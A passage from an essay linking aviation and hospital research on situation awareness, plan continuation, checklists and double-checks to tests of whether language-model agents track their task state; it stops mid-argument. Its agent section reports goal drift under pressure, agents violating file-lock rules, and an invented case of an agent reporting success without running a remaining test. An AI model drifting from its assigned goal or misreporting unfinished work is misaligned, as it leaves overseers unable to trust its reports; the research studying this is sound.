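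It is also not always wrong to hold on. *Behind Human Error* gives the example of a sensor on the patient's finger that measures oxygen in the blood. It can be unreliable when circulation is poor, so a low reading may be either false or an emergency. Changing course can have high costs as well. After an explosion on the Apollo 13 spacecraft in 1970, flight director Glynn Lunney repeatedly asked his team to confirm that they should shut off a second fuel cell. Doing so would give up two-thirds of the command and service module's power supply for good. Lunney later described this as stalling, but he had good reason to be sure before taking a step he could not reverse. (The explosion had in fact already closed the valves.)

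So a person has to judge how much contrary evidence is enough to change a diagnosis. Someone who changes it after every odd reading will abandon many correct diagnoses, which is the false-alarm problem again. Fixation means keeping a diagnosis when there is clearly enough evidence to change it. Reviewers usually decide how much evidence was enough afterwards, when they know which diagnosis was right.

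### Continuing with the plan

Pilots make a related error when they carry on with a plan after conditions have changed. Judith Orasanu and colleagues called this plan-continuation error. In a typical case, a crew continues an approach into a thunderstorm instead of diverting. Unlike a misdiagnosis, the original plan was often sound but became wrong as the weather worsened or the fuel ran down.

*Behind Human Error* describes how this can happen on the ground. An aircraft gets a coat of de-icing fluid and joins the queue for take-off. The fluid becomes less effective over time, so each delay raises the risk of ice on the wings. Going back for more fluid means losing the place in the queue and more delay. No single extra minute seems to justify going back. In several crashes, crews accepted too long a wait and ice contributed to a failed take-off.

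Orasanu and colleagues examined an official US study of 37 airline accidents between 1978 and 1990, and classed about three-quarters of the crews' tactical decision errors as continuing with the original plan. But accident records leave out the crews who continued and landed safely. Rhoda and Pawlak used radar and flight data from the area around Dallas–Fort Worth airport to study arriving aircraft that met storms. About two-thirds flew through the storms instead of going round them. Aircraft were more likely to fly through when close to the airport or following another aircraft.

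Nearly all of those flights landed safely, so pilots who continue usually see a good outcome, which makes plan continuation hard to unlearn from experience alone. The safe landings also complicate the idea that the pilots had lost awareness. Some may not have realised how severe the storm was, which would be a failure of comprehension or projection. Others may have understood the risk and accepted it because they were late or because the aircraft ahead had got through. Researchers could tell the two groups apart by questioning pilots in a simulator, but not from radar tracks.

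### The dispute over the concept

Many accident investigators nevertheless treat lost awareness as the explanation. Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher and one of the concept's main critics, notes in *The danger of losing situation awareness* (2015) that 85% of the reports Australia's transport safety bureau produced in 1996 referred to a loss of situation awareness. He repeats the psychologist John Flach's warning from the 1990s about circular reasoning, in which an investigator infers from a pilot's wrong action that the pilot had lost situation awareness, and then uses that loss to explain the action.

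Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, had set out the wider case against folk models. Their main example was complacency, the idea that people stop watching automation they trust. They argued that such concepts replace one label with another instead of breaking a large idea into measurable parts, that no evidence could prove them false, and that people stretch them to cover situations they were never meant to explain. Critics make the same charges against situation awareness. Dekker and Hollnagel proposed that researchers concentrate on what people do and infer less about their states of mind.

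In 2008, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied that a large body of experimental evidence supports situation awareness. Researchers can measure it through behaviour, bodily signals and self-reports, and can support those measurements with computer models. Parasuraman and his colleagues also argued that situation awareness is distinct from performance, so it is not just another name for success and failure, and that claims about it can be shown to be false.

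SAGAT provides much of the support for this reply. The researcher scores the operator's answers against the simulator's records, independently of how well the operator performed, so someone can score high and perform badly, or the reverse. The claim that awareness matters for performance therefore predicts that people with higher scores will perform better, and this prediction could turn out to be false.

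Endsley's meta-analysis found average correlations with performance of 0.46 for SAGAT and 0.41 for SPAM, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, objected that she had averaged only the positive correlations that were statistically significant or nearly so. She reasoned that not every aspect of awareness is relevant to every measure of performance. That is plausible, since knowing the fuel level will not improve a radio call. But she used significance to decide which results were relevant, which guaranteed a favourable average.

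The typical study had 24 participants, and with so few people a positive correlation must reach about 0.34 to be significant on the test Endsley used. Averaging only the significant results from such studies therefore gives a correlation above 0.34, even if the true relationship is much weaker.

Endsley also scored each study on how well awareness predicted performance, and one significant result was enough for full marks. The typical study reported three results. If the true correlation were 0.29, a single test would be significant 41% of the time, but at least one of three independent tests would be significant 79% of the time. If there were no true correlation, 14% of studies with three independent tests would still get full marks.

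Bakdash and colleagues recalculated the average from all 241 correlations reported in 38 of the papers. A later, larger meta-analysis, Bakdash (2021), covered ten measures of awareness. The last column below shows the squared correlation, which is the share of variation in performance that awareness scores statistically account for.

| Analysis | Average correlation | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|
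| Endsley's results, averaged over the methods | 0.46 | 21% |
| All 241 correlations from 38 of the papers | 0.29 | 8% |
| 678 correlations from 77 papers | 0.26 | 7% |

Results in the larger analysis also varied widely, with individual correlations plausibly ranging from −0.15 to 0.60. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a newer meta-analysis of 87 studies, again reports a moderate positive association with performance. On average, then, better situation awareness goes with better performance, but the relationship is usually modest and may be absent in some tasks.

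The true link between awareness and performance may be stronger than the measured one, because random error in either score lowers the correlation between them. A SAGAT score, for example, may be based on only a few questions asked at a few moments. If half of the variation in awareness scores and a fifth of the variation in performance scores were random error, a measured correlation of 0.26 would correspond to a true one of 0.26 / √(0.5 × 0.8), or about 0.41. It is hard to know how large the correction should be, because there is little good evidence on how reliable most measures are.

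A correlation between situation awareness and performance does not show that awareness causes good performance. Skilled pilots may know more about the situation and also fly better for other reasons. Bakdash warns that training or displays that improve awareness may not meaningfully improve performance. A designer who wants better performance would have to measure it directly rather than infer it from a higher SAGAT score.

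Parasuraman and colleagues are right that researchers can measure situation awareness and test claims about it. Their case applies to experiments in which researchers questioned participants during the task. It gives little support to accident reports that infer lost awareness from the crash itself, and Dekker's criticism of those reports holds. The 85% figure shows how popular the phrase was with investigators, not that it was wrong in any given case, but its circular use is more worrying because the phrase was so popular.

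An investigator can avoid circular reasoning by naming the fact that the crew missed or misread and giving the evidence for it. The Helios pilots, for example, mistook the cabin warning for the take-off warning because both used the same horn. This explanation suggests a fix, whereas saying that the pilots lost situation awareness adds nothing to the account of the crash. In 2011, US regulators required older 737s to have separate warning lights for the two conditions.

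## Testing whether an agent knows the state of its task

Researchers have to stop a simulator to ask a pilot what they believe, but they can copy a language-model agent's whole trajectory and question the copy. They first need to decide what the agent should know, and the usual term for this knowledge can mislead them.

### Two meanings of situational awareness

In AI research, "situational awareness" usually refers to what a model knows about itself. *Me, Myself, and AI*, which introduced a test of more than 13,000 questions, defines it as a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances. Examples include knowing that it is a language model and being able to tell whether it is talking to the public or taking a test.

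The older meaning of situational awareness, from aviation, also appears in the AI literature. *AI Awareness* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) defines the term as keeping an accurate picture of the external environment and anticipating how it will change. *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) defines it as self-knowledge, but lists a benchmark about ships and world news among the tests for it. This section concerns only knowledge of the task, which a model can lack even when it has self-knowledge. For example, it might recognise that a task is a test and still be wrong about which file it has just edited.

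### The three levels in an agent

Endsley's levels apply fairly directly to agents. Perception means reading tool results and noticing when one is missing. Comprehension means working out what the results imply for the goal, and projection means predicting what an action will change.

*MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a failure of perception. An agent had to message two colleagues about their passwords. After writing to Mike Chen, it tried to switch to Mark Johnson's conversation with a faulty click command. The page still showed Mike's conversation, but the agent carried on as if the switch had worked and sent Mark's information to Mike.

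Two copies of the same model can disagree about what is on the screen. *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) examined systems in which one copy plans and another acts. The two copies' accounts of the current state conflicted at a rate of 26.5% for Opus-5 and 41.6% for GPT-5.6-sol. Replacing screenshots with structured text lowered the rates to 9.6% and 2.5%. Much of the disagreement therefore came from reading the screen. Random variation between samples explained only a small part of the disagreement in Opus-5.

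Comprehension is harder when no single message contains the fact the agent needs. Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, built a small file system in which an agent had to archive unlocked log files and leave locked ones alone. The first message gave the state of every lock. Later, a background job sometimes locked or unlocked a file and reported the file's name but not its new state, which the agent had to work out from the message history.

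The small model Qwen3-8B broke the rule in 22.8% of its attempts to move or delete a log file when it did not write out its reasoning, and in about 2% when it reasoned before each command. When asked directly whether particular files were locked, it separated locked from unlocked files with an AUROC of 0.99 if the last stated value was still current. If a switch had made that value out of date, the AUROC was 0.28, worse than guessing, because the model tended to give the old value.

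Evidence about projection is more limited. When an agent repeats a command that has just failed, its actions alone do not show whether it expected a different result or had not predicted any result.

### Old notes, lost goals and stalled plans

An agent's own notes can preserve a fact that is no longer true. Mouseli and Moayedi selected 75 cases in which a note correctly said that a file was unlocked, and then announced a switch that locked it. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 31 cases when it had its notes and in 10 when the researchers removed them. But notes helped when they were still correct. In another 75 cases, where the note said "locked" and nothing had changed, having the notes reduced forbidden moves from 19 to 3.

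Reasoning reduced the errors caused by old notes from 75 to 21. In all 21, the same file had already switched at least once, so the model may have confused the new announcement with an earlier one. In a rerun, labelling each announcement with its place in the sequence reduced the errors from 26 to 13.

Qwen3-8B is much weaker than the models in current agents, so its error rates are a poor guide to theirs. However, it had the full history in its context. In a longer task, the software might have left one of the announcements out of a summary, and the model could not then have worked out the state of the lock by reasoning.

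An agent can also lose track of its goal. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) found that all the agents it tested tended to drift further from their goals in long tasks that required them to adapt under pressure. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), Menon, Saebo and colleagues repeated the work with newer models. The agents managed investments with instructions to maximise profit, but also received messages urging them to favour companies with low emissions. Over 30 steps, every model except the oldest, GPT-4o-mini, kept to the goal.

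The researchers then had the newer models take over a trajectory in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal, and several others continued in the wrong direction. Their continued drift resembles the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues found, except that another model had made the earlier errors.

In a related test, agents had instructions to switch partway through from cutting emissions to making profit. Most models that took over from GPT-4o-mini after the switch identified the new goal. They put new money into profitable companies but kept the old environmental holdings, which the instructions required them to sell. Unclear instructions can explain some drift. GPT-5-mini kept fully to the profit goal only when the prompt explicitly included existing holdings in the budget.

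Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Memory*, tried to detect agents that keep acting without getting anywhere. Their system maintains a written list of "gaps", meaning facts the agent still has to find out and things it still has to achieve. Over the last few steps, it calculates

health = 1 − P × max(S, R)

P is the share of gaps that have stayed open throughout, S is the share of steps without progress, and R measures how often the same state recurs. If three of four gaps stay open, four of five steps make no progress and R is 0.5, health is 1 − 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.4. The system calculates health separately for missing facts and unfinished work and uses the lower result. When health falls below a threshold, the system blocks the useless action, breaks the loop or directs the agent back to the open gap.

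On RCA-100, a test of diagnosing faults in software services, the system found stalls in 74% of runs with Kimi-K3 and 53% with GLM-5.3. Kimi-K3 still diagnosed slightly more faults correctly than GLM-5.3, so stalling does not always lead to failure. Removing stall detection and recovery lowered the accuracy of a third model, Qwen3.7-Plus, from 38.8% to 34.0%.

This method would not reliably catch a fixation error. In diagnostic tasks, it counts any sufficiently large change in the agent's confidence as progress, so an agent that grows steadily more confident in a wrong diagnosis appears to be making progress. The agent in the invoice example would also have passed, because it moved quickly from one step to the next.

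### Questioning a copy of the agent

A freeze-probe test adapts SAGAT to agents. The researcher chooses a step, copies the trajectory up to that point, adds a question to the copy and records the answer. The original agent never sees the question. The researcher then scores the answer against the tool logs and a saved copy of the files.

Suppose a researcher freezes the invoice task after the main tests pass and before the agent reports success. The answers below are invented.

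| Question | Level | Copy's answer | True state | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which program file have you changed? | Perception | `invoice/tax.py` | `quote/tax.py` | Wrong |
| Did the main tests pass? | Perception | Yes | Yes | Right |
| Which planned steps remain? | Comprehension | Refund test and report | Refund test and report | Right |
| Do the passing tests show that the fault is gone? | Comprehension | Yes | No, they also pass on the old code | Wrong |
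| What total will the faulty invoice show if you recompute it now? | Projection | The correct total | One cent off | Wrong |

The researcher can score the first three answers from the logs and the plan. To score the other two, the researcher has to run the tests on the original code and recompute the invoice on the saved files. The agent has never recomputed the invoice, so "I can't tell" would be a better answer to the last question than a confident prediction. A good test would allow that answer and count it separately.

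Questioning a copy of an agent disturbs the agent less than questioning a pilot disturbs the pilot, who remembers the interruption and may learn something from the question. The researcher can put each question to a fresh copy and then discard it, so that no question gives away the answer to another. It is also practical to repeat a question many times or to probe every step.

The copy can still look things up in its context, which makes the test closer to SPAM than to SAGAT. To find out what the agent's notes preserve, a researcher could delete the original tool results from the copy's context.

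The copy's role and whether it reasons before answering can also change its answers. The disagreements between planners and actors suggest keeping the copy in the same role as the original. Reasoning raised Qwen3-8B's AUROC on out-of-date values from 0.28 to 0.77. A copy allowed to reason before answering therefore shows what the agent could work out, which may be more than it had worked out by that step.

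Some agents already write down the information a researcher would probe for. *Agent-BRACE* (2026) trains an agent to keep a written account of the task's state, with a probability for each belief. A researcher could score that account without freezing the task, although writing it may change how the agent behaves.

### Right answers and wrong actions

In the example, the copy answers that the refund test still has to be run, because the question prompted it to check the plan. The original gets no such prompt and goes on to report success without running the test.

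Mouseli and Moayedi found the same gap between what a model can report and how it acts. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B committed 112 violations involving log files. In 106 of them, the last stated value was "locked" and no switch had followed. The model reported this kind of fact almost perfectly when asked. On a set of saved histories, giving the model an accurate table of every lock just before its command reduced violations from 49% to 32% of attempts, while letting it reason reduced them to 6%.

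Activation patching suggested a reason. The model's answer about a lock depended mostly on activations at the question's tokens, while its choice of command depended more on activations in the earlier history. Adding a question to probe the agent may therefore trigger a process that it doesn't use to choose its next action.

Larger models can also ignore a correct record. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026) had agents manage purchasing projects in which users requested steps out of order, cancelled some and mentioned others that were already finished. The table gives Qwen3-235B's strict success rate, without per-turn reasoning, on whole projects.

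| How the agent received the state of the task | Success |
|---|---|
| Conversation only | 38% |
| Accurate checklist at every turn | 55% |
| Instruction at every turn, such as "already done" | 84% |
| The same instruction, with software refusing forbidden steps | 98% |

In one run, the agent noted that the checklist marked a step as done, then ordered it again. Agents did better with an unverified record they wrote themselves than with the accurate checklist. Writing the record may have made them work out the state, much as reasoning did for Qwen3-8B. But on another benchmark, where agents had to recognise from ordinary text when an action was due, they did better with the displayed record. Reasoning at each turn also narrowed the differences between the four conditions.

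A freeze-probe test should record an agent's actions as well as its answers. *MIRAGE-Bench* already covers actions, but not answers, by freezing an agent's context just before a likely error and asking for its next action. A researcher could question one copy of the frozen agent and let another act. If the first copy answers correctly and the second acts wrongly, the agent had access to the relevant fact but did not use it.

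### A benchmark, an architecture and a training method

*Towards Benchmarking Situational Awareness of Large Language Models* (Tang, Chu and colleagues, 2024) introduces SA-Bench, a set of 1,966 questions based on Endsley's levels of situation awareness. Models assess ships from technical data, which tests perception and comprehension, and predict events from news reports, which tests projection. GPT-4o had the best overall results of the models but trailed people by 18.1%, and models were especially poor at predicting when events would happen.

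Those models are now old. The benchmark's more basic limitation for judging agents is that each question supplies all the information at once and the model takes no actions. A model could therefore score well without being able to keep track of changes it had made itself.

In *Governing the Transition to Action*, Hildebrandt (2026) designs a system to advise air traffic controllers. The same three levels, perception, comprehension and projection, are the first three of its ten requirements. Several language-model agents watch simulated traffic and record events in a shared database, while others look for conflicts and predict flight paths. If one agent predicts a conflict in four minutes and another predicts that it will resolve itself, a supervising agent must reconcile them before the controller sees any advice. The system can only read data, so the controller still issues every instruction.

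Hildebrandt calls self-monitoring the hardest requirement. To check whether the system's confidence is justified, designers need to know the true state, which a simulator records but real operations often do not. The system must also recognise situations beyond its competence. Agents checking one another may not help much if they all use the same model, because they are likely to make the same errors. Every extra check also takes time that a controller may not have. Hildebrandt has not yet tested whether the proposed design improves controllers' decisions.

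A third approach trains the agent to recognise when it needs help. In *Agentic Knowledgeable Self-awareness*, Qiao, Qiu and colleagues (2025) built the training text for their method, KnowSelf, by comparing a model's proposed action at each step with the action in a successful example. If the two matched, the text contained only the action. If they matched on a second try, the text included the wrong action, a marker for reflection, the reasoning and the corrected action. If the model failed twice, the text included a marker for requesting outside knowledge. A second training stage used the model's remaining errors as examples to avoid.

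In a simulated household, Llama-8B trained this way scored 84.3%. With the same model, the best comparison method scored 78.4%, and a method that supplied knowledge at every step scored 77.6%. KnowSelf used knowledge on only 15% of actions. Its lead over the best comparison method was smaller on a simulated shopping site, where it scored 67.1% against 63.9%.

The reflection marker resembles what Sellen called action-based detection, because the agent writes a wrong action and replaces it before the software carries it out. But the training data treats any departure from the example as an error, even if another action would have worked. The marker also shows only that the agent expects to need more thought. An agent that is wrong about the state of the task could be confident as a result and leave the marker out.

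### Predicting a result and checking it

An agent can use projection to check for errors by writing down what it expects before it acts and comparing that with what happens. In the invoice task, it might write, "After this edit, `invoice/tax.py` will be the only changed program file, and the customer's invoice will show the correct total." The list of changed files would contradict the first prediction, and a recomputed invoice would contradict the second. A vaguer prediction, that the main tests would pass, would have come true without revealing any error.

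Planning programs compared the expected and actual effects of their actions before language models did. *Hierarchical Task Network planning in the Goal Lifecycle* (2026) describes "immediate expectations", the effects that a program's latest action should have. The designer lists the effects that matter, and after the action the program checks each one against the state of the environment. *EMPIRIC* (2026) applies the method to robots. If an agent expects two glued blocks to rise together but they separate, the robot stops and the agent can revise its plan or its model of the glue.

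*PreAct* (2026) uses predictions to save time. When an agent repeats a familiar computer task, the software replays stored actions and checks that the screen looks as expected before each one. It calls the language model only when the screen differs. The paper notes a loose resemblance to theories of learning from prediction errors, but a mismatch only switches control from the replay to the language model. In Holroyd and Coles's model, the size of the error also drives learning.

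In *Outcome-Aware Agents* (2026), the agent simulates the consequences of each option before choosing one. It rejects options that would become unsafe and declines to act if none remain. This can prevent errors that appear in the simulation, but an error in the simulation itself would be detected only if the predicted result were compared with the actual one.

Little direct evidence shows how much accuracy an agent gains from stating its expectations. The closest measurement comes from Luo and colleagues, whose system checks each update to the agent's picture of the task against the latest observation and earlier evidence. Without that check, Qwen3.7-Plus's score fell from 88.8% to 73.9% on household tasks and from 38.8% to 31.1% on software faults, but only from 45.0% to 44.5% on medical diagnosis. The agent updates these beliefs after seeing a result, so the figures do not measure the benefit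 of predicting the result beforehand.

On the software faults, the complete system also used about five times as many tokens as an agent working from the plain transcript, so extra computation may explain part of its overall advantage. A direct test would run the same agent on the same tasks with and without written predictions, keeping computation equal. It would also have to count false alarms, since a mismatch can mean the action was right and the prediction was wrong.

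## Checklists and second checkers in cockpits and hospitals

Airlines and hospitals schedule checks at fixed points in the work, often by a second person, rather than relying on people to notice their own errors. These procedures are written steps, so an agent designer could copy them more directly than a brain signal or a pilot's intuition. But observers in cockpits and on hospital wards have found that the checks miss many errors and that people often skip or shorten them.

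### How the checks work

Airline pilots usually prepare an aircraft in two passes. First, a pilot sets the switches from memory in a fixed order, called a "flow". The crew then runs a checklist of the most critical items. As Dismukes and Berman (2010) explain in *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit*, one pilot reads out a challenge, such as "landing gear". The other looks at the item and gives a set response, such as "down, three green", which refers to the lights that show the wheels have locked. The first pilot then looks at the item too. A pilot calls for each checklist at a set stage of the flight and announces when it is complete.

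On every flight, one pilot flies the aircraft, by hand or through the autopilot. The other, the monitoring pilot, reads most checklists and watches both the aircraft and the flying pilot. Captains and first officers commonly swap these roles between flights. *Enhancing Flight-crew Monitoring Skills Can Increase Flight Safety* (Sumwalt, Thomas and Dismukes, 2002) describes how US Airways changed the title "pilot not flying" to "pilot monitoring" to make the duty clear. The airline also told pilots to confirm each entry in the flight computer with the other pilot before activating it, watch what the aircraft did next, and intervene if necessary.

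During a climb or descent, the monitoring pilot calls out when the aircraft is 1,000 feet from its assigned altitude. The call reminds both pilots to watch the aircraft level off and confirms that they have the same altitude in mind. An automatic chime sounds at about the same point, so the call is a separate check only if the pilot makes it before the chime.

Controllers and pilots check each other by read-back. If a controller clears an aircraft to descend to 8,000 feet, the pilot repeats the instruction and the controller listens for any difference. Read-back can reveal that the pilot misheard, but not a slip like that of Alexander's captain, who understood 8,000 feet but set 3,000. The other pilot can catch that only by looking at the display.

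Surgical teams use a 19-item checklist from the World Health Organization (WHO). They complete one part before the anaesthetic, one before the first cut, and one before the patient leaves the operating theatre. The second part is called the surgical pause, or time-out. Everyone stops work and gives their name and role. The team confirms aloud who the patient is, which operation they are about to do, and where on the body. They also discuss what might go wrong and check that the patient has had any necessary antibiotics.

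When nurses double-check a drug, a second nurse verifies what the first has prepared. *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook, Li and colleagues, 2020) studied a children's hospital where the second nurse had to check the doctor's order, the dose for the child's weight, the time of the last dose, the drug, the calculation, the amount prepared and the patient's identity. The check is independent if the second nurse does all this without hearing the first nurse's answers. It is "primed" if the first nurse suggests an answer, for example by holding up a syringe and saying, "This is 5 millilitres, isn't it?"

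### What an observer saw on 60 flights

Ben Berman, an airline pilot, sat in the spare cockpit seat on 60 ordinary flights at three airlines and tried to record every departure from the airline's procedures, however small. He recorded 899, an average of 15 per flight, with a range from 1 to 38. Dismukes and Berman call them deviations because not all were errors. A pilot might reasonably delay a callout to listen to a controller, for example. Each flight offers many opportunities to deviate, since one airline's checklists alone contained 197 challenges and responses, and Dismukes and Berman estimate that pilots deviated on well under 1% of them.

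Only 18% of the deviations were trapped, meaning that someone noticed and corrected them. The rate varied greatly by type. In the table, primary procedures are the tasks of operating the aircraft, such as setting its systems, navigating, communicating and planning. The table lists only some of the types in each category.

| Category | Type of deviation | Recorded | Trapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | All | 391 | 22 (6%) |
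| | Callout late or omitted | 211 | 12 (6%) |
| | Verification omitted | 113 | 1 (1%) |
| Checklist use | All | 194 | 28 (14%) |
| | Flow skipped and items set while reading the checklist | 48 | 1 (2%) |
| | Response without looking | 43 | 7 (16%) |
| | Checklist not started | 13 | 10 (77%) |
| Primary procedures | All | 314 | 111 (35%) |
| | Autopilot control panel | 18 | 14 (78%) |
| | Coordination with controllers | 33 | 25 (76%) |
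| | Aircraft systems set wrongly | 62 | 32 (52%) |
| | Planning for contingencies | 57 | 3 (5%) |
| | Continuing an unstable approach | 10 | 0 |
| All | | 899 | 161 (18%) |

Crews caught wrong settings far more often than poor plans, which resembles the difference between slips and mistakes in other studies. A pilot can see a wrong altitude on a display and compare it with the clearance. When a plan is missing, there is much less to see. On one flight, a controller reported that braking on the runway was only fair, and neither pilot commented or recalculated the landing distance.

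The crews also showed plan continuation. An approach is unstable if the aircraft's speed, path or settings are outside the airline's limits at a given height. On nine flights, the approach was still unstable when the rules required the crew to abandon it. One crew abandoned the approach and the other eight continued, though all of them stabilised the aircraft before landing.

Crews caught only one of 113 omitted verifications, which suggests that they rarely check whether a verification has been done. An omitted check usually has no visible effect, because the item was already correct. Dismukes and Berman examined outcomes on 31 of the flights and found that 89% of deviations had no effect beyond slightly weakening the safeguards. Pilots therefore get little feedback when their checking becomes careless.

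The other pilot caught 63% of the 161 trapped deviations, and the pilot responsible caught 17%. Other people, including Berman, caught most of the rest. Controllers caught only 17, whereas they had detected more than half of the errors in Alexander's incident reports. Pilots corrected only about 3% of their own recorded deviations, but Berman may have missed those they corrected immediately.

Other studies found higher trapping rates. Klinect and colleagues (1999) reported 36% in line audits, in which observers ride along on normal flights, and Thomas and Petrilli (2006) reported 63% in a simulator. Dismukes and Berman suggest that simulators do not reproduce all the pressures and opportunities for error of real flights. Dismukes and Berman also deliberately recorded very minor deviations, which most line audits probably leave out.

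The counts support that second explanation. Klinect's observers recorded 1.84 errors per flight, and crews trapped 36% of them, or about 0.7 per flight. Berman recorded about 2.7 trapped deviations per flight, four times as many, but out of a much larger total. His lower percentage is therefore not evidence that his crews were less alert.

Berman's figures have limits too. Only one observer could go on each flight, so nobody could test whether a second observer would have recorded the same deviations. He also could not tell whether a pilot had missed a deviation or had noticed it and said nothing.

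### Why checks fail

In *Designing a Better Error Trap* (2010), Berman and Dismukes describe a captain who answered "Closed" to the challenge "Doors?" while looking down at a flight bag. The rear cargo door was open, and the first officer caught the error. Another captain looked directly at a switch that was off and said it was on. Berman and Dismukes suggest that this captain saw the expected setting instead of the actual one.

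The pilot strongly expects the switch to be in the right position because it has been on almost every previous flight. They may also remember setting it a few minutes ago, or confuse today's flight with an earlier one. Practice makes the checklist faster, but it can also make the response so automatic that the pilot gives it without realising that they haven't looked.

A wrong setting can survive several checks in this way. Repeated checks give much less protection than they seem to if the same expectation affects all of them. The Helios pilots missed the pressurisation setting in their preflight procedure and again in two checklists. On one of Berman's flights, a first officer forgot to change a pressurisation setting, and the crew then missed the error in two checklists that covered the same panel.

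Pilots also find it tedious to check something they have just set. In 48 cases, they skipped all or part of the flow and set the items as they read the checklist. This saves time but turns two passes into one, and any item in the flow but not on the checklist may never get done.

Interruptions cause other omissions. In *Checklists, Monitoring, and Multitasking in Cockpit Operations* (2008), Dismukes and Berman describe a crew that started the approach checklist early, put off the last two items and forgot them. People who stop partway through a task often don't form a clear intention to return to it.

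Monitoring also tends to lapse when the crew is busiest, which is when errors are most likely. Pilots made the 1,000-foot call late or not at all about a third of the time. Many made it only after they heard the chime. If they had set the wrong altitude, the chime might not have sounded at the right point, and a call prompted by it would not have exposed the error.

Rank also affects monitoring. Captains monitoring a flying first officer trapped 27.9% of the first officer's deviations, while first officers monitoring a flying captain trapped only 12.1% of the captain's. Captains and first officers made similar numbers of deviations, so the gap is not explained by captains making fewer. First officers may have noticed fewer deviations or been less willing to mention them.

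Simulator studies by Judith Orasanu, Ute Fischer and colleagues suggest that reluctance to speak up is part of the reason. Captains tended to correct the other pilot with commands, while first officers tended to hint and were less likely to object if the captain might lose face. But when pilots of either rank explained why they had said nothing, they most often said that the error seemed too minor, and next most often that they hadn't noticed it. A pilot who objects to every trivial deviation may create a tense cockpit, so monitoring pilots need a threshold for raising an alarm, as any detector does.

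### Trials of the surgical checklist

In a study published in 2009, Haynes and colleagues tested the WHO checklist in eight hospitals in eight cities, some rich and some poor, by comparing patients before and after the hospitals introduced it. According to *Surgical checklists*, deaths fell by 47% and complications by 36%. The rate of major complications fell from roughly 11% to 7%.

In 2014, Urbach and colleagues published a much larger before-and-after study of hospitals in Ontario, Canada. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* reports that the study covered 109,341 patients before the checklist and 106,360 after. The adjusted death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant.

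In both studies, anything else that changed in the hospitals over the same period could have affected the results. Haugen and colleagues used a stronger design in two Norwegian hospitals, introducing the checklist to different surgical specialties in a random order, and reported in 2015 that complications fell.

The wider evidence is mixed. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, includes a US study of 6,935 patients. In that study, infections after bowel surgery fell from 24.1% to 11.5%, but the death rate and seven other infection rates did not change significantly. With nine comparisons, one significant result could easily be due to chance.

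The results of the eight-hospital and Ontario studies likely differ in part because Ontario's patients had much lower death and complication rates to begin with, which left less room for improvement. The Ontario study also relied on routine hospital records, which can miss complications that researchers on the wards would find. Differences in how well teams used the checklist may also have contributed. Ontario required hospitals to report their compliance publicly, and they reported very high rates, but a completed form does not show that everyone stopped and listened.

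These results are also only indirect evidence about error detection. The checklist prompts staff to give antibiotics and discuss risks, which could help patients even if the pause never exposed an error. The pause could catch a planned operation on the wrong side of the body without visibly changing the death rate, because such errors are rare.

### Trials of double-checking drugs

In *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019), Koyama and colleagues reviewed 13 studies and rated only three as good. One of the three measured only how often nurses followed the procedure. Another observed 1,058 doses in a Finnish hospital and found that errors were less likely when nurses double-checked.

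The third was a randomised simulation with 43 pairs of nurses. In the double-check group, 33% of pairs caught a wrong dose, compared with 9% in the single-check group. For a wrong drug, the rates were 100% and 54%. However, the double-check group gave insulin and the single-check group gave a sedative, and nurses may be more careful with insulin whatever the procedure. The estimates were also very uncertain because there were so few pairs.

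Larger randomised trials on real wards had other problems. In one, nurses reported their own errors anonymously in the double-check group, while researchers searched patients' records for errors in the single-check group. Because people report few of their errors, this difference would make double-checking look more effective than it was.

Westbrook and colleagues avoided that problem by having trained observers follow 298 nurses as they gave 5,140 doses to children. A reviewer who did not know whether nurses had double-checked a dose then compared what the observers saw with the patient's records. Hospital policy required an independent double-check for 3,563 of the doses.

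| Check carried out where policy required an independent double-check | Doses |
|---|---|
| Independent | 36 (1.0%) |
| Primed | 3,296 (92.5%) |
| Incomplete or none | 231 (6.5%) |

There were 72 errors per 100 double-checked doses and 71 per 100 doses that were not double-checked. Double-checking took the second nurse an average of 6.4 minutes per dose. The study therefore provides good evidence that primed checks achieved little, but it could not test independent checks because nurses hardly ever did them. Even for primed checks, the comparison group was small enough that the data were compatible with anything from a 35% reduction in the odds of an error to a 21% increase.

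Nurses also chose to double-check 416 of the 1,577 doses for which the policy did not require it. The double-checked doses had 29 errors per 100, compared with 37 per 100 for the doses that nurses checked alone, and the difference remained significant after adjustment for factors such as experience and interruptions. Nearly all of these double-checks were primed too, so independence cannot explain the lower error rate. Nurses may have asked for help when they had a specific doubt, or the more careful nurses may have asked more often.

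Some checks fail because they leave out the step that went wrong. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* describes 29 errors that reached the simulated patient although nurses could have caught them at the double-check. In 14 of them, the nurses checked the faulty step and approved it. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation for hospital staff, participants completed a median of one of the seven double-check items. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* lists reasons that nurses do not follow the procedure, including interruptions, heavy workloads, the lack of a second nurse and a belief that the check is unnecessary.

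In response to Koyama's review, the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, which works to prevent drug errors, agreed that good studies were scarce but argued that this should not stop hospitals from using independent checks judiciously. That is a reasonable reading of the evidence up to then, which offered little support for or against independent checks.

### What independence is worth

A second checker adds most when the two people miss different errors. If each misses a share m of errors, and r is the correlation between their misses, then

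share that both miss = m² + r × m × (1 − m)

The first term is the share of errors that both checkers would miss if their misses were unrelated. The second is the extra share they both miss because they tend to overlook the same errors. The table shows the results when each checker misses 10% of errors.

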